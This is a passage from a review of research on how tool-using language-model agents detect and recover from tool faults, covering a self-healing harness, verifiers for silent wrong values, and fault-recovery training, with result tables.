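Since different faults need different remedies, a harness can try to choose the right one automatically. Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, built a harness that does this in a loop:

1. It records each call and reply, and looks for signs of failure, such as a timeout, a missing field or two sources that disagree.
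2. It infers the type of failure from those signs.
3. It chooses a response within a fixed budget. For example, it retries after a timeout, rewrites rejected arguments, and fetches new data when the old data is out of date.
4. A verifier checks the outcome. If the verifier rejects it, the harness treats the rejection as another sign of failure.
5. When the budget runs out, the harness stops, returns a limited result or passes the task to a person.

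They compared this harness with simpler ones on 100 synthetic tasks. To isolate the effect of the harness, they used fixed rules in place of a live language model. Overall success was 98.8% for the self-healing harness, 94.5% for one that only retried and 93.8% for one that made a new plan after each failure. The table shows success in runs where a fault occurred.

| Fault | Retry only | New plan | Self-healing |
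|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 62.9% | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| Unavailable tool | 64.4% | 44.0% | 75.3% |
| Changed schema | 62.7% | 62.8% | 89.6% |
| Partial response | 59.0% | 61.1% | 89.7% |
| Malformed output | 68.8% | 71.1% | 98.2% |
| Stale data | 73.1% | 64.6% | 100.0% |
| Contradictory evidence | 85.7% | 68.6% | 100.0% |

The 100% for stale data is compatible with AgentCheck, where no remedy helped with stale values, because Babu and Agrawal designed all the faults in this test to be detectable. A harness that detects stale data can fetch new data. In AgentCheck, Llama received an old census figure and nothing flagged it as a problem.

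The choice of remedy mattered most when the harness had only one attempt. The success rate was 94.0% with self-healing and 85.3% with retries alone. With five attempts, the rates were 100% and 99.2%. Retrying worked well partly because the test redrew the faults on each attempt, so many disappeared. Retrying would do much worse against permanent faults. The self-healing harness made more calls, averaging 3.25 per task compared with 2.24 for retries alone.

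Babu and Agrawal tested silent faults separately by replacing correct tool results with plausible wrong ones. The five setups without a verifier returned undetected wrong answers in 13.2% to 17.6% of completed runs. The self-healing harness had the highest rate when its verifier was off, so its ability to choose remedies did not help. With the verifier on, the rate was 0% and every task succeeded.

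That result shows what a good verifier could achieve, but an ordinary one would probably do worse. Each task came with an expected answer and a success criterion, and a silent fault was defined as a value that broke the criterion. A verifier that can test the same criterion will therefore catch every such fault. For order 4471, the verifier would need to know independently that the customer paid 84.50 euros. Babu and Agrawal also caution that their result applies only to the kinds of fault they injected.

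Their test with a live model was much smaller. The model succeeded in 30 of 30 runs with the verifier and 29 of 30 without it. The harness detected a failure in 14 runs with the verifier and 6 without it. This suggests that the verifier detected more problems, but the tasks were too easy to show whether this improved the answers.

### Training on faulty tools

Training could in principle teach a model to handle faults without a warning or a special harness. PALADIN, a method by Vuddanti and colleagues, adds execution errors to recorded tool-use sessions and trains agents to recover from them. Kraishan cites a recovery rate of 89.86% for PALADIN, compared with 23.75% for untrained agents. Execution errors are easy to notice, so this result doesn't show whether the trained agents would question a plausible but wrong total.

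Fission-GRPO, subtitled "Learning to Recover from Execution Errors", has the same focus. Zhu and colleagues cite it as another way to train agents for recovery.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on one kind of disturbance helps with another. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing the right tool and arguments. The training data contained typing errors, reworded requests, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions of a tool's cost or speed, but no failed calls. In the test, the first tool call returned an error, and the model had to make the correct call on its next turn.

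| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy without a fault | Accuracy after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Before tool-use training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Trained to imitate clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean data | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on altered data | 64.3% | 41.2% |

After an error, the model trained with reinforcement learning on clean data lost 31.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the model trained on altered data lost 23.1. Zhou and colleagues describe this as closing about 27% of the gap. But the original model lost only 23.7 points, so much of the benefit came from avoiding the damage done by training on clean data. The model trained to imitate clean examples almost never recovered, perhaps because its training examples included no failed calls.

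Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying. The model gave up without another call in about 240 cases, down from 380. Wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so some of the extra attempts were mistaken.

A model can show this persistence without good judgement. The test used timeouts, rate limits, refused logins, server errors, malformed replies and changed parameters, and it gave full credit only for another correct call. A model that always tried again would therefore do well, even though it should stop and ask after a 403 error.

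None of this training has been shown to help with silent wrong values. Persistence alone wouldn't help, because an agent that receives a wrong value such as 48.50 has no failed call to repeat. To train agents to catch these faults, a developer would have to provide some evidence against each false value, or the agent could only guess which results were wrong. The training data would also need plenty of correct results, some of them surprising, so that an agent couldn't earn rewards by doubting everything.
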